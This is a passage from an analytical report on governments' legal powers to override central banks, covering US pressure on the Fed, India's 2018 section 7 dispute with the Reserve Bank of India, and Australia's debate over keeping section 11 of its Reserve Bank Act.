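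The United States offers some evidence on whether pressure works without an override power. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, used Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 to find days on which serving politicians or officials publicly pressed the Federal Reserve. Three AI language models classified the reports, and the researchers kept a classification only if at least two models gave the same one. This narrowed nearly 11,700 articles to 923 events in which a US politician commented on the Fed. The researchers then sorted these events by whether the politician wanted easier or tighter policy.

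Each instance of pressure for easier policy lowered the interest rate investors expected in the near future by about one hundredth of a percentage point. That equals raising the chance of a quarter-point cut at the next meeting by about four percentage points. The effect disappeared beyond three months. Pressure for tighter policy had no detectable effect.

Politicians often call for lower rates when the economy is weak, so investors might have expected a cut anyway. Baretti and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for economic conditions. They also found a larger response when the Fed's Board of Governors was politically aligned with the administration, which economic weakness alone would not explain. Investors may expect friendly appointees to be more responsive to pressure, although such appointees might also agree with the president without it.

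An older study by Havrilesky, which Baretti and colleagues describe, looked at the Fed's own decisions. It counted government signals in Wall Street Journal articles between 1964 and 1991. Each additional signal was associated with a change of about 0.05 percentage points in the Fed's interest rate. These small effects could add up during a long pressure campaign, but neither study shows that a president can move interest rates by a large amount.

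No president can direct the Fed to set a particular rate, so any influence must have come from something else, such as appointments, the threat of dismissal or a shared view of the economy. A researcher who found the same pattern in Canada could easily attribute it to the directive power, perhaps wrongly.

The market data give only limited support to the idea that investors punish interference. Over the whole period, pressure for lower rates weakened the dollar but did not raise investors' inflation expectations or make markets more volatile. Baretti and colleagues cite preliminary work by Frankovic and Karau that found a harsher reaction during President Trump's second term, with higher expected volatility, higher gold prices and lower share prices. Investors were then reacting only to words and attempted dismissals. An actual direction might provoke a much stronger reaction, because it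 would remove any doubt about who was setting policy.

### Why public debt may change the calculation

Governments with large debts have an extra reason to want low interest rates. Money and Banking's *Fiscal dominance* (2025) defines fiscal dominance as a situation in which fiscal pressures lead or force a central bank to give up price stability to help finance public debt. An IMF table in economist Ricardo Reis's lecture *Financial Repression in the XXIst Century* (2025) puts the gross public debt of advanced economies at 110% of annual output in 2025 and projects 113% for 2030. At 110%, each extra percentage point of interest costs the government 1.1% of annual output once it has refinanced all its debt.

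*The perils of narrowing fiscal spaces* (2026), a BIS working paper, models how government debt could constrain a central bank. Higher interest rates add to the debt, and the model limits how much debt the country can carry, so there is a maximum interest rate the central bank can set. That maximum falls as public finances worsen. After a rise in energy prices, the central bank may reach it just as inflation is accelerating, and inflation then lasts longer.

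In that model, the bank holds back because raising rates further would cause severe economic damage and a political backlash. To an outsider, this would look much like the anticipation effect, since both would produce low interest rates and no directions. But repealing the override power would not reduce the debt. The paper is theoretical, so it shows how such a limit might work, not that any particular central bank has reached it.

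High debt may make an override more expensive as well as more tempting. In *High public debt in the Americas*, Amaral, Guerra and colleagues (2026) found that when debt and interest costs are high, budget deficits have a larger effect on the extra return that investors demand for risk, and changes in that return have a larger effect on short-term inflation expectations. They didn't study directions to central banks, but investors who already worry about a government's finances would probably react badly if it took control of interest rates.

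Suppose a government has debt equal to 110% of annual output, a fifth of it short-term, and orders the central bank to cut its rate by one point. If the rate on the short-term debt falls by the same amount, the government soon saves about 0.2% of output a year. If investors respond by demanding half a point more on long-term bonds, the government eventually pays an extra 0.4% or so of output a year. It would lose money overall, but the savings would come first, and a government close to an election might care more about those.

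Recent conflicts have mostly taken place where no override power exists. In *Two words that worry global central bankers the most*, Irwin (2026) reported in August that the Japanese government was pressing the Bank of Japan not to raise interest rates, and that President Trump had renewed his attempt to fire Lisa Cook. Irwin judged that efforts to undermine central banks had achieved only modest success. Even appointments had not reliably given Trump what he wanted. Kevin Warsh, his recent choice to lead the Fed, strongly suggested that the Fed might act on interest rates unless it became confident that inflation was falling.

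Future conflicts may be about financial stability rather than interest rates. In *Fiscal dominance redux* (December 2026), Reis warned that rising debt would put pressure on central banks to subordinate financial stability to the government's need for money. For example, a government could want rules that encouraged commercial banks to hold more of its bonds. A record of directions on monetary policy would not show this pressure.

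### What can be inferred from non-use

Canada's 59 years without a directive show that a weak trigger need not lead to frequent directives. If there had been an independent 5% chance of a directive every year since 1967, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The British record since 1998 is less informative, because with the same 5% chance each year, a run of 28 years without a direction would happen about 24% of the time.

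These calculations treat every year as alike, which overstates how informative the record is. Inflation was low for several decades and ministers had few reasons to intervene, so those years offer little evidence of what would happen with high debt and repeated energy shocks. The record also comes from stable democracies, where Binder found less pressure on central banks. A country with weaker courts and a less independent press could copy Canada's clause and get a very different result.

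Non-use also doesn't show that the power has no effect, since the bank in Lohmann's model may adjust its policy to suit the government a great deal or not at all without ever receiving a direction. So it would be a mistake to repeal an override power because nobody uses it, or to keep it because its disuse seems to show it has done no harm. Either choice has to be justified by what the power is for and how it would work.

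An unused procedure may also fail when a government needs it. No British court has ruled on what counts as extreme economic circumstances, and no Treasury official has had to spend a weekend drafting an order that replaces the Bank's objectives. Officials could rehearse much of the procedure without issuing a direction, including drafting the order, consulting the Governor and checking the parliamentary timetable.

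Better records would help to answer the harder question of whether the bank is yielding to government pressure. A law could require the bank to record its staff's interest rate recommendation for each meeting and every contact with ministers about the decision, and to publish both after several years, as Japan does with the full records of its Policy Board. Researchers could then check whether decisions moved away from the staff's advice after ministers objected, even if no minister ever issued a direction.

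## India in 2018: the first steps towards a direction

In 2018 the Indian government began the procedure for directing its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), but never gave a direction. The public learned of this from leaks to the press. Less than six weeks later the bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned.

### One sentence of law

Section 7(1) of the Reserve Bank of India Act 1934 lets the central government, after consulting the bank's governor, give the bank any directions it considers "necessary in the public interest". The section does not require an emergency, a vote in Parliament or an end date, and the government does not have to publish or explain its directions (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). The Act also does not define the public interest, and final authority seems to rest with the government (Conventus Law, 2018).

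The 1948 law that nationalised the bank, which private shareholders had owned, also inserted the present section 7 into the Reserve Bank of India Act. The section took effect on 1 January 1949. In *A fraught relationship*, the columnist T. C. A. Srinivasa-Raghavan traces its wording to the power that Britain gave its Treasury in 1946, and the two clauses are almost identical. He writes that the RBI wanted the government to accept responsibility for any direction, but the government agreed only to prior consultation. This conceded little, because the British clause already required consultation.

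Britain removed monetary policy from its government's power to direct the central bank in 1998, but India made no such change to section 7. According to Business Standard's *Stressed assets can govt give directions to RBI on policy and regulations*, most Indian laws on regulators contain a similar power, and no government had ever used section 7 on the RBI's regulations or policies.

Governments had other ways to prevail. Section 11 lets them remove a governor without giving grounds, and they appoint every member of the bank's central board. The full board has 21 members, and the governor is one of the 15 who can vote. Srinivasa-Raghavan claims that governments have always got their way when they really wanted to. In 1974 the RBI refused to double the credit limit of Maruti, the car company of the prime minister's son, Sanjay Gandhi. The government waited for the governor's term to end and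 appointed someone more pliant.

### What the government wanted changed

India's state-owned banks had made many bad loans. On 12 February 2018 the RBI told banks to act as soon as a borrower was a day late with a payment. If a bank could not settle the problem with a large borrower within 180 days, it had to begin insolvency proceedings. Many power companies were in trouble because state electricity distributors paid them late or they could not get enough coal. These companies wanted an exemption.

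The RBI was also restricting weak banks through its prompt corrective action scheme, which limits a bank's lending and expansion when its finances fall below set thresholds. Open's *An Institutional Stand-Off* reports that 11 of the 21 listed state-owned banks were under these restrictions. The government faced an election in spring 2019 and wanted more credit to reach the economy. ISAS's *Ferment at the Reserve Bank of India* (2019) names housing, construction and small and medium-sized industry as the areas where the two sides differed. Ministers also wanted the RBI to supply more cash to the financial system, especially after defaults at the infrastructure lender IL&FS in September made it harder for other non-bank lenders to borrow.

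Piyush Goyal, who had run the finance ministry temporarily that summer, put the government's case in BloombergQuint's *NDA Ministers Blast RBI Functioning Under Patel, Led By Jaitley*. He compared the restrictions on weak banks to changing the rules halfway through a cricket match, and complained that the RBI had added profitability to a test that once covered only capital. He was wrong, since the original 2002 scheme also counted bad loans and return on assets. He also made a more serious complaint about accountability, that the RBI had tightened the rules without approval from its board or the government.

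In *On the Importance of Independent Regulatory Institutions*, RBI deputy governor Viral Acharya (2018) argued that hiding banks' losses makes the system look stable for a while but leaves taxpayers with a larger bill later. Taxpayers were already paying, since 1.53 trillion of the 2.11 trillion rupees of new capital planned for state-owned banks in October 2017 was to come from the government, according to an earlier speech by Acharya that the BIS reproduces.

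The most sensitive dispute concerned the RBI's own reserves. Section 47 of the Act requires the bank to pay its profits to the government after setting money aside for losses and similar needs, so setting aside more leaves less for the government. The RBI paid 659 billion rupees for 2015–16, 307 billion for 2016–17 and 500 billion for 2017–18, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament reproduced by TaxTMI.

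In August 2018 the news agency Cogencis reported that the government thought the RBI had 3.6 trillion rupees too much capital and wanted the RBI to hand it over. In Firstpost's *Why would anybody think that the independence of the central bank is* (2018), Subhash Chandra Garg, the finance ministry's economic affairs secretary, called the request a "figment of imagination" and said the government had never made it, orally or in writing. Goyal also denied any plan to transfer the capital to the government, but said that the RBI could have used it to support banks. Since the government owned most of the weak banks and would otherwise have had to find the money itself, using the capital this way would have been closer to a transfer than he implied.

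Acharya quoted the former deputy governor Rakesh Mohan, who argued that such a transfer raises no new revenue over time. Suppose the RBI sells bonds worth 1 trillion rupees that pay 7% interest and gives the proceeds to the government. The RBI then earns 70 billion rupees less each year, so it has that much less profit to hand over. The government has in effect borrowed the money without adding to its reported debt.

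None of the section 7 letters that the press described was about interest rates. But Garg's later book lists the rate rises of June and August 2018 among the government's grievances, according to Editorji's *PM Modi compared ex-RBI Guv Urjit Patel to a 'snake who sits*. Garg blames Patel for the rises, although Patel had only one of six votes on the committee that set the rate, plus a casting vote.

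### From a court case to the governor's resignation

Section 7 came up because power companies challenged the February circular, which the Allahabad High Court described in *Independent Power Producers Association of India vs Union of India* as a mandatory direction to banks. On 27 August, the day the first 180-day deadline expired, the court asked the government to consult the RBI under section 7 within 15 days. Garg said he had been told that the RBI's own lawyer suggested the consultation.

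The government then used the procedure for matters not before the court. Businessworld's *Govt cites never used powers for resolving issues with RBI* reports at least three letters under section 7(1). The Wire's *Modi govt has invoked never used powers to direct RBI governor* noted that the recent letters seemed to concern other subjects, such as the restrictions on weak banks. All Sarkari Exam's *Section 7 of the RBI Act* (2018), a digest for exam candidates, dates a letter about using the RBI's reserves to provide liquidity to 10 October. But an unnamed source in BloombergQuint's *Government Initiates Consultations With RBI Under Rare Provision* (2018) said the letters had gone out by late September. The government does not publish such correspondence, so the dates remain uncertain.

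On 14 September Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Patel and two deputy governors. Garg, who was there, describes the meeting in *We Also Make Policy* (2023). By his account, the government had already turned to section 7 because it was frustrated that the more it wanted to talk, the less Patel communicated. Patel's presentations lasted two hours, and all his recommendations were for the government. According to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi compared then RBI Guv Urjit Patel to snake who sits*, Garg writes that Modi lost his temper and compared Patel to a snake sitting on a hoard of money, because Patel would not put the reserves to use. Garg was on the government's side and published this five years later, but the story hardly supports his own earlier claim that the dispute over the reserves was imaginary. Even if the government never asked for 3.6 trillion rupees, he describes a prime minister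 who was angry about how the RBI handled its reserves.

Patel's own book, *Overdraft* (2020), offers little help with the section 7 letters because, according to a review in The Book Review, it does not deal with the arguments over the bank's independence and dividends. The Wire's *In Urjit Patel’s ‘Overdraft’, a Peek at How India’s Bankruptcy Code Was* reports that Patel felt he and the finance minister agreed about the bankruptcy law until mid-2018. Rediff (2020) notes that Goyal was temporarily in charge of the ministry at that time.

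The RBI's board met on 23 October and adjourned after eight hours without agreement. Three days later Acharya gave his lecture in Mumbai, on a theme that Patel had suggested. He compared governments to cricketers in a short match, who need runs quickly, and central banks to players in a five-day Test, who also have to survive until the next session. He praised the government for making interest rate decisions independent and asked for the RBI to have similar freedom in supervising state-owned banks and managing its own finances. He warned that governments that did not respect their central bank would "sooner or later incur the wrath of financial markets".

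The economist Prabhat Patnaik (2018) argued in *The Government-RBI stand-off* that this position was undemocratic because it put decisions affecting people's lives beyond voters' reach and let financial markets, which speculators dominate, guide policy. Acharya had said in the lecture that parliamentary scrutiny and transparency hold a central bank to account. That answers part of the objection, but parliamentary scrutiny does not let voters change a banking rule they dislike.

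On 31 October newspapers reported that the government had invoked section 7. In a statement that day, the Finance Ministry called the RBI's autonomy "essential" within the framework of the Act and said that the government and the RBI both had to be guided by the public interest. It added that governments never publicised the subjects of their consultations, only final decisions. Dhasmana noted in *Did it or didn't it?* that the ministry had avoided saying whether the government had invoked the section.

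The rupee, share prices and government bonds all did well that week, and on 2 November Garg pointed this out in a tweet that asked whether this was the wrath of the markets. His reply proved little, because the government had not issued a direction and because oil prices were falling, which helps a country that imports most of its oil.

By the next board meeting, on 19 November, the government had apparently decided not to issue a direction. A source in Chinmaya IAS's *Easing of PCA framework on the cards at board meeting* said the government saw no need to raise the tension. After nine hours, the board reached what Central Banking's *Urjit Patel* page calls a compromise with concessions to the government. The board agreed that an expert committee would review the RBI's reserves, and that the government and the RBI would jointly choose the committee's members and terms. It also asked the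 RBI to consider relief for small firms with debts of up to 250 million rupees, and referred the restrictions on weak banks to the RBI's supervisory board.

Patel resigned on 10 December, four days before the board was due to meet again and nine months before his term ended. Shaktikanta Das, a former finance ministry official, replaced him the next day. Some later accounts say Patel cited policy differences, but The Economist's *Urjit Patel, the head of the Reserve Bank of India, resigns* reported at the time that he gave only "personal reasons". Modi said in January 2019 that Patel had first asked to leave six or seven months earlier. That would still place the request around the middle of 2018, when, by Patel's account, relations over the bankruptcy law began to sour.

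Acharya was more direct in a 2020 book, quoted by The Wire. He wrote that the RBI had to foil attempts to change how it was governed and so "lost its governor on the altar of financial stability". This suggests that the board's powers mattered to the RBI's leaders at least as much as the letters did.

### What "invoked" means

According to BloombergQuint's source, section 7 would count as invoked only if the government gave a direction. The opposition politician P. Chidambaram disagreed. He tweeted that earlier governments had not invoked the section in 1991, 1997, 2008 or 2013, and asked why anyone needed to invoke it now.

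There is a case for calling the letters a first use of section 7. No earlier government is known to have cited the section when it consulted a governor, and citing it made the threat of a direction more immediate. Once the government had genuinely consulted Patel on a subject, it needed only to consider a direction necessary in the public interest, and could have issued one the next day.

But section 7 only gives the government the power to issue directions. Ministers don't need that power to write to a governor, and the letters did not oblige the RBI to change a rule or even to reply by a certain date. Garg said in November that "it was a consultation", and Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, spoke in December of "discussions".

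In 2018 the Indian government opened consultations under section 7 but never exercised its override power. A list of directions should therefore include none for India. Formal consultations should be listed separately, because a threat that ends without a direction can still change policy.

During the dispute, Rediff (2018) warned that such consultations tend to be "a one-way street". A letter citing section 7 was unlikely to persuade a governor who had not already been persuaded, and the government would then have to give a direction or back down in public. This is a good reason for caution, but in this case the government gave no direction and hardly had to back down, because it could work through the board instead.

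### Whether section 7 reaches the interest rate

Parliament added a chapter to the Act in 2016 that probably prevents ministers from directing the RBI on its main interest rate. The government sets an inflation target every five years after consulting the bank. A six-member Monetary Policy Committee then sets the rate needed to meet it, and its decision binds the bank. Three members come from the RBI, the government appoints the other three, and the governor has a casting vote.

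If the committee voted for 6.5% and ministers directed the RBI to apply 6%, the bank should follow the committee, because section 45Z provides that the new chapter prevails over anything inconsistent elsewhere in the Act, including section 7. The chapter also lets the government send the committee its views in writing, a right that would be of little use if ministers could order the rate they wanted.

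This protection covers only the rate at which the RBI lends to banks for short periods. The government could still try to use section 7 to make the RBI buy bonds or reduce the cash that banks must hold with it. If the purchases were large enough, market interest rates could fall well below the committee's rate. The RBI could object that such a direction would prevent it from carrying out a binding decision, but no court appears to have decided which directions would do so.

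The government could also stop the committee from meeting by not replacing its appointees, who serve a single four-year term. A meeting needs four members, and the RBI supplies only three. In September 2020 the RBI had to postpone a meeting for about a week because the new members were not yet in place. The Act does not make clear who would set the rate if the vacancies lasted for months. If that job fell back to the governor, section 7 might apply to it again.

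Indian law is therefore almost the reverse of Canada's, which allows directives on monetary policy but not on other matters. The government's defenders could argue that Parliament chose to protect only the interest rate decision and left regulation to ministers, who answer to voters. The RBI would reply that regulation needs protection for the same reason interest rates do. Looser rules for weak banks can increase lending before an election, while the losses come later.

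### What happened to the disputed policies

Ministers got at least part of what they wanted on each subject, but not always because of the letters.

| Subject | What the government or borrowers wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies' debts | Exemption from the February circular | The Supreme Court struck down the whole circular in April 2019 |
| Weak banks | Looser restrictions | The RBI released five state-owned banks in January and February 2019 |
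| Small firms | Relief for struggling borrowers | On 1 January 2019 the RBI allowed banks to restructure some loans to firms owing up to 250 million rupees |
| Liquidity | More cash in the financial system | The RBI bought more government bonds from October 2018 |
| The RBI's reserves | A review of how much capital the bank needed | A committee reported in August 2019 and the RBI made a record payment |

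The Supreme Court based its ruling on banking law, not section 7. It held that the RBI could order insolvency proceedings over specific defaults with the government's authorisation, but could not impose a general rule. Patel found this hard to understand, because it rejected a transparent rule but allowed case-by-case decisions. The other changes also had ordinary explanations. The government put new capital into several of the weak banks before the RBI released them, and the trouble among non-bank lenders would have given any governor a reason to supply more cash.

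Bimal Jalan, a former governor of the RBI, chaired the committee on the reserves. It recommended that the bank keep 5.5% to 6.5% of its balance sheet as a buffer against losses, made up of realized profits. It also advised against paying out unrealized gains, such as increases in the value of the bank's gold and foreign currency. These gains made up most of the 9.6 trillion rupees of capital that ministers had been discussing.

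The RBI's board chose 5.5%, the lowest figure allowed. This released 526 billion rupees set aside in earlier years. Choosing 6.5% would have released about 116 billion, so the lower figure gave the government about 410 billion rupees more. With the year's ordinary surplus of 1.234 trillion, the total payment came to 1.76 trillion rupees (about $25 billion), three and a half times the previous year's.

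Even so, the released reserves were only about a seventh of the 3.6 trillion rupees in the 2018 reports. The bank had kept most of its capital, and future payments would follow a published rule. But the committee had given the board a range, and the board, which the government had chosen, picked the figure that paid the government most.

### What the threat achieved

The letters probably put pressure on Patel, but their effect is hard to separate from the board's. The government had appointed the board's voting members and wanted the board to take a greater part in policy. The Act lets the governor run the bank alongside the board, except where the board's regulations provide otherwise. A majority of the board could therefore have tried to limit his authority without a government direction. The board is the more likely cause of the compromise of 19 November, because ministers had reportedly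 ruled out a direction by then. But Patel could not be sure they would keep to that, so the anticipation effect may also have played a part.

The larger changes came after Das took over. Appointing a governor who shares ministers' views is slower than giving a direction, but it influences every later decision. The rate-setting committee cut interest rates in February 2019, but inflation was about 2%, well below the 4% target, so the cut is poor evidence of political influence. Acharya decided to leave early, and The Wire reported that he would return to New York University in August 2019 instead of 2020. In July 2019 the government moved Garg, who had been on its side of the dispute, to the power ministry. Onmanorama's *Demanding finance secretary Garg loses out to RBI honchos* (2019) reports that he applied for early retirement.

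The dispute also harmed the government. ISAS's *Heavy Government Hand Likely Forcing RBI Governor Out* (2018) describes Patel's resignation as a surprise that embarrassed ministers, who spent the following days defending themselves. Jaitley told critics that the government was "the sovereign" and that earlier prime ministers had forced governors out. Jawaharlal Nehru, for example, had told Governor Rama Rau that the bank must follow the government's economic policy, and Rau resigned. This example supported Jaitley's argument, but it also showed that governments could interfere without using section 7.

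### The safeguards that were missing

Most of the safeguards in other countries' laws would not have helped, because they apply only once a government gives a direction. For example, neither Canada's duty to publish a directive nor Britain's three-month limit would have affected the letters of 2018.

A stricter trigger might have done more. If the Act had required extreme economic circumstances, as section 19 does in Britain, a threat over loans to small firms would have been hard to take seriously. Requiring a difference of opinion would have changed nothing, since the two sides obviously disagreed. Requiring approval from both houses of Parliament would also have weakened the threat, because the ruling party had a majority only in the lower house.

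The RBI had no right to make a formal written statement like the one Australia's central bank board makes, so Patel's deputy made the bank's case in a public lecture. The lecture discussed Argentina at length but never mentioned the section 7 letters. Ministers never had to publish exactly which rules they wanted to change or why.

That is a reason to prefer a formal direction to a long private dispute. Bhattacharya argues in *Govt-RBI spat* that using section 7 is risky but protects the RBI from blame and makes the government accountable for its influence. This argument holds only if the direction is public, which section 7 does not require. If ministers had openly ordered the RBI to ease its restrictions on weak banks, voters would have known whom to blame for any later losses.

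In a footnote to his lecture, Acharya mentions that his colleague Michael Patra proposed a different remedy, a referee to settle disputes between governments and central banks, much as the World Trade Organization does between countries. A referee would produce a clear winner and a public record, but it would also let one more unelected body overrule the government, and ministers would want to appoint its members.

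A simpler rule would regulate the consultation itself. The government would have to send the governor a draft of the direction it was considering, and the governor would have two weeks to reply in writing. If the government issued no direction within 30 days, the consultation would end and ministers would have to start again, so they could not keep the central bank under threat of a direction for months. The government would have to publish the draft and the reply when the consultation ended, whether or not it issued a direction. If they discussed a weak bank, publication could frighten its depositors into withdrawing their money, so the law could allow a delay of, say, six months in such cases, with a parliamentary committee receiving both documents in confidence straight away.

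## Keeping or repealing the power: Australia, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 the Australian government introduced a bill to give up its power to overrule the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) on monetary policy. Two former governors of the bank urged Parliament to keep the power, and a year later the government agreed to keep it. Nearly everyone involved wanted an independent central bank, but they disagreed about whether the elected government should still be able to overrule it. Australia had first faced that question in the Great Depression.

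### The conflict of 1930 and 1931

Edward Theodore became Treasurer in October 1929, days before the Wall Street crash. Australia's central bank was then the Commonwealth Bank. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Robert Menzies and the Creation of the Reserve Bank* (2025), it had started in 1911 as a government-owned commercial bank and later took over issuing banknotes. Ministers had no legal power to direct it.

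The economist John Hawkins describes what followed in a profile of Theodore for the Australian Treasury. In April 1930 Theodore proposed a separate central bank with a new board. Sir Robert Gibson, the Commonwealth Bank's chairman, objected, and the opposition-controlled Senate did not pass the bill. Later that year the government renewed Gibson's term, although it could have appointed someone else.

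In early 1931 Theodore planned to expand credit until prices returned to their level of the late 1920s. Gibson wrote in February that the bank would cooperate if wages, pensions and social benefits came down. In March the cabinet approved a bill to issue £18 million in notes without gold backing. Farmers would get £6 million, and the rest would support employment at £1 million a month. In April the Senate rejected the bill, and Gibson told Theodore that the bank would give the government no further help.

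The Senate then called Gibson to give evidence on 6 May (Hansard, 1931). The Spectator (1931) reported with approval that he had refused to support the government's "inflationary schemes". Ministers could now resign, default or cut spending. In June they accepted the Premiers' Plan, an agreement with the states that cut government spending by 20%. Unemployment peaked at 32% in 1932, according to Matt Grudnoff's *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)* (2024), written for the Australia Institute, a think tank. He argues that repealing the override would allow this to happen again.

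The episode supports an override less clearly than Grudnoff suggests. Existing law required gold worth 25% of the note issue, so Theodore needed a new law to issue notes without gold backing. An order to the bank could not have changed that requirement. The Senate also opposed him, so an override would have helped him get around an elected chamber as well as an unelected chairman. His plan also may not have worked. Hawkins credits Theodore with anticipating the economics of John Maynard Keynes, but Keynes praised the Premiers' Plan at the time, though he objected to parts of it, such as the wage cuts.

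The dispute showed what can happen when the law does not provide for a disagreement. In October 1930 Labor's members of parliament voted 26 to 14 to direct the bank to create credit, but they had no way to enforce the vote.

### Why governments kept the power

A royal commission on banking concluded in 1937 that if the government and the bank could not settle a conflict by discussion, the bank should carry out the government's policy. Ben Chifley, a member of the commission, later became prime minister. *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, by CPSA, a pensioners' group that campaigned for the power, dates the override to a 1945 law under Chifley. The 1945 reforms also replaced the bank's board with an advisory council of bank and Treasury officials.

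Robert Menzies's Liberal government disliked Labor's banking policies but kept the override when it created the RBA in 1959. The Liberal senator William Spooner, quoted by the legal scholar Shireen Morris (2025) in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, said no government would interfere lightly but it had to reserve the right to disagree. He said it should do so only by bringing the disagreement before Parliament, "so that all may see the effect of it".

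In 1981 the Campbell Committee, a government inquiry into the financial system, considered proposals to make the bank fully independent. Supporters of the proposals feared that politicians would avoid raising interest rates when necessary. The committee replied that full independence would replace political discretion with "bureaucratic" discretion and would be inconsistent with democratic government. It saw no need to change section 11.

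The committee was defending a different system from today's. Morris notes that the Treasury ran monetary policy for years after 1959, and that the RBA became independent in practice only gradually from the 1980s. But the principle still held in 1996, when the government and the incoming governor, Ian Macfarlane, issued a joint statement recognising the bank's independence. They added that the override procedure was so politically demanding that it reinforced that independence.

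### The case for repeal

The RBA was under heavy criticism by 2022, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, appointed three reviewers to examine it. In November 2020 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, had said that the board did not expect to raise interest rates for at least three years. The board began raising them in May 2022 and had lifted the main rate from 0.1% to 4.35% by December 2023.

The RBA Review (2023) made 51 recommendations, the first of which included repealing the government's power to override the bank. The reviewers accepted that no government had used the power, but warned that conventions can break down and that a government might use it, or threaten to, in a way that undermined the bank. They wanted Parliament to set the bank's goals in law and ministers to have no power to overrule its decisions.

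Two of the reviewers, Gordon de Brouwer and Renée Fry-McKibbin, defended the recommendation at a Senate hearing in February 2024. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* (2024), de Brouwer argued that nobody had used the power, that similar countries lacked one, and that it belonged mainly to the executive, whereas Parliament should check the bank. He also presented repeal as part of wider reforms to make the bank more transparent and accountable. Treasury officials agreed with him.

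Nick McKim, a senator for the Australian Greens, asked where the idea had come from, because none of the 78 published submissions to the review had proposed it. De Brouwer said it "arose in the conversations that we had as a panel". The idea's origin within the panel helps explain why the main objections surfaced only after the government had accepted the recommendation.

### Whether an unused power matters

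Macfarlane, governor from 1996 to 2006, told the hearing that repeal would be "a big mistake". The Coalition Senators, Liberals then in opposition, quote him at length in their dissenting report. He valued section 11 for irreconcilable disputes, which he thought might happen once or twice a century. If they arose at random at that rate, there would be a chance of about 27% to 52% of going 65 years without one. The record since 1959 is therefore consistent with his estimate and gives little reason to think the power useless.

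He also said that senior people at the bank were very conscious of the power and talked about it a lot. Steven Hamilton, an economist and former Treasury official, argued that the law's existence affects how the bank behaves.

Morris gives two examples of ministers using the power as a threat. Paul Keating, a Labor Treasurer who later became prime minister, once threatened to use it to make the RBA raise interest rates, and says the threat worked. In 1982 the Liberal Treasurer, John Howard, wanted the RBA to release some of the money that banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent it to home buyers. The departing governor, Harold Knight, warned that a formal request would start a "civil war", but Howard made the request and announced it. When the new governor, Robert Johnston, suggested alternatives, Howard asked whether the RBA was refusing and raised the possibility of an override,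 and the RBA agreed.

This is unusually direct evidence of the anticipation effect. Morris thinks such threats are useful because they make both sides talk and reconsider. But Howard got a popular housing measure that the bank had resisted, which is close to what the reviewers feared. The 1982 episode is a better argument for repeal than the fact that nobody had ever issued an order.

The current governor, Michele Bullock, told senators that she did not think the power affected how the board worked and that she was "agnostic" about keeping it. Her view and Macfarlane's can both be right, because in Lohmann's model the threat of an override changes policy only in serious disputes.

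### The claim about other countries

Luke Yeaman, a senior Treasury official, told the committee that Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union had no executive override. He left out the UK and Canada, which both have one. They are probably the best comparisons for Australia, because they are parliamentary democracies whose central banks also have only instrument independence. The European Union is a poor comparison, since no single government could reasonably expect to overrule a bank that sets interest rates for some twenty countries. New Zealand is a doubtful example of a country without an override, because its ministers can have the central bank's goal replaced for up to a year.

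Australia's power is therefore uncommon, but it is in line with the countries whose systems most resemble its own. Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, added that nobody at international meetings had ever cited section 11 to him as a reason to doubt the bank's independence. The committee's Labor majority still cited assurances in its conclusions from the reviewers and the Treasury that repeal would bring Australia into line with comparable jurisdictions.

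### Ministers or Parliament

De Brouwer stressed that Parliament could still overrule the RBA by passing a law. He objected to a power that pitted ministers directly against the central bank.

Macfarlane replied that a government in a crisis would then pass "hastily put together legislation". Costello thought this legislation might leave out the present safeguards, such as the duty to put both sides' arguments before Parliament. The RBA's general counsel told the hearing that, without section 11, the government would have to decide whether a dispute was serious enough to legislate. A new law might impose a particular outcome, change the bank's powers or create a new procedure for settling disputes.

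The most convincing argument for keeping an override is that a procedure Parliament writes in calm conditions is likely to be better than one ministers draft while markets are falling. Hamilton pointed out that removing the governor instead might not work, because the board would still control the interest rate.

Costello was less convincing when he said that Parliament would give up the power only if it did not trust itself. Section 11 gives the power to ministers, who can use it without a vote in Parliament, so repeal would not have reduced Parliament's own authority.

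The reviewers' approach would also have made it harder for a government to win a dispute with the bank. Australian governments often lack a majority in the Senate, so a minister who needed a new law might not get one. In 1931 the Senate sided with the bank. This check could restrain a reckless minister, but it could also cause deadlock if the central bank were stubborn. Requiring both houses to vote on each order would have met de Brouwer's objection and kept a procedure ready for use, but neither the repeal bill nor the final Act included this requirement.

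### Credibility and hidden pressure

The reviewers' economic argument was that people expect lower inflation when politicians cannot interfere with the central bank. They pointed to Argentina and Turkey, where interference had contributed to persistently high inflation, and to research by Ed Balls and two co-authors on independence and inflation. They acknowledged that their evidence of credibility did not establish causation.

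That evidence supports independence in general but has little bearing on section 11. The reviewers themselves noted that investors expected Australian inflation to return to low levels, and the override was in force at the time. De Brouwer, Bullock and the Treasury all told the hearing that the RBA was already independent. Balls had advised Gordon Brown when Brown made the Bank of England independent but kept a power to overrule it, so Balls's support for independence is not obviously a case for repeal.

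The reviewers' warning is harder to dismiss, because nobody can prove that a future government will respect conventions. But repeal would remove only one means of political control. The Treasurer appoints eight of the nine people who set interest rates: the governor, the deputy governor and the six outside members of the Monetary Policy Board. The governments of Turkey and Argentina got the policies they wanted by replacing governors or changing the law, and repealing section 11 would not prevent an Australian government from doing either.

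Grudnoff expects governments without an override to use other methods, such as filling the board with allies, threatening its members in private or rushing through a change to the Act. Private pressure would be the worst of these for accountability, since the public would think the board had decided freely. Bernie Fraser, governor from 1989 to 1996, made a similar prediction in a submission that Johnston quotes in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. He called section 11 a "safety valve" and thought that without it, politicians would sooner or later find other ways of "clipping the bank's independence".

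The former governors' support for the override carries some weight, because central bankers have an interest in being harder to overrule. But their prediction is untested, and an override does not stop ministers from using the other methods. In 1982 the override gave Howard something to threaten the bank with. Section 11 makes an order public but does not require ministers to disclose a threat that succeeds.

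### Who answers for interest rates

Some defenders of the override would want it even if it had no effect on inflation. Grudnoff argues that voters can punish a government for a mistaken override but can't punish the board for its own mistakes. John Hawkins, who also gave evidence to the committee, thought section 11 balanced the bank's independence with democratic principles and should stay.

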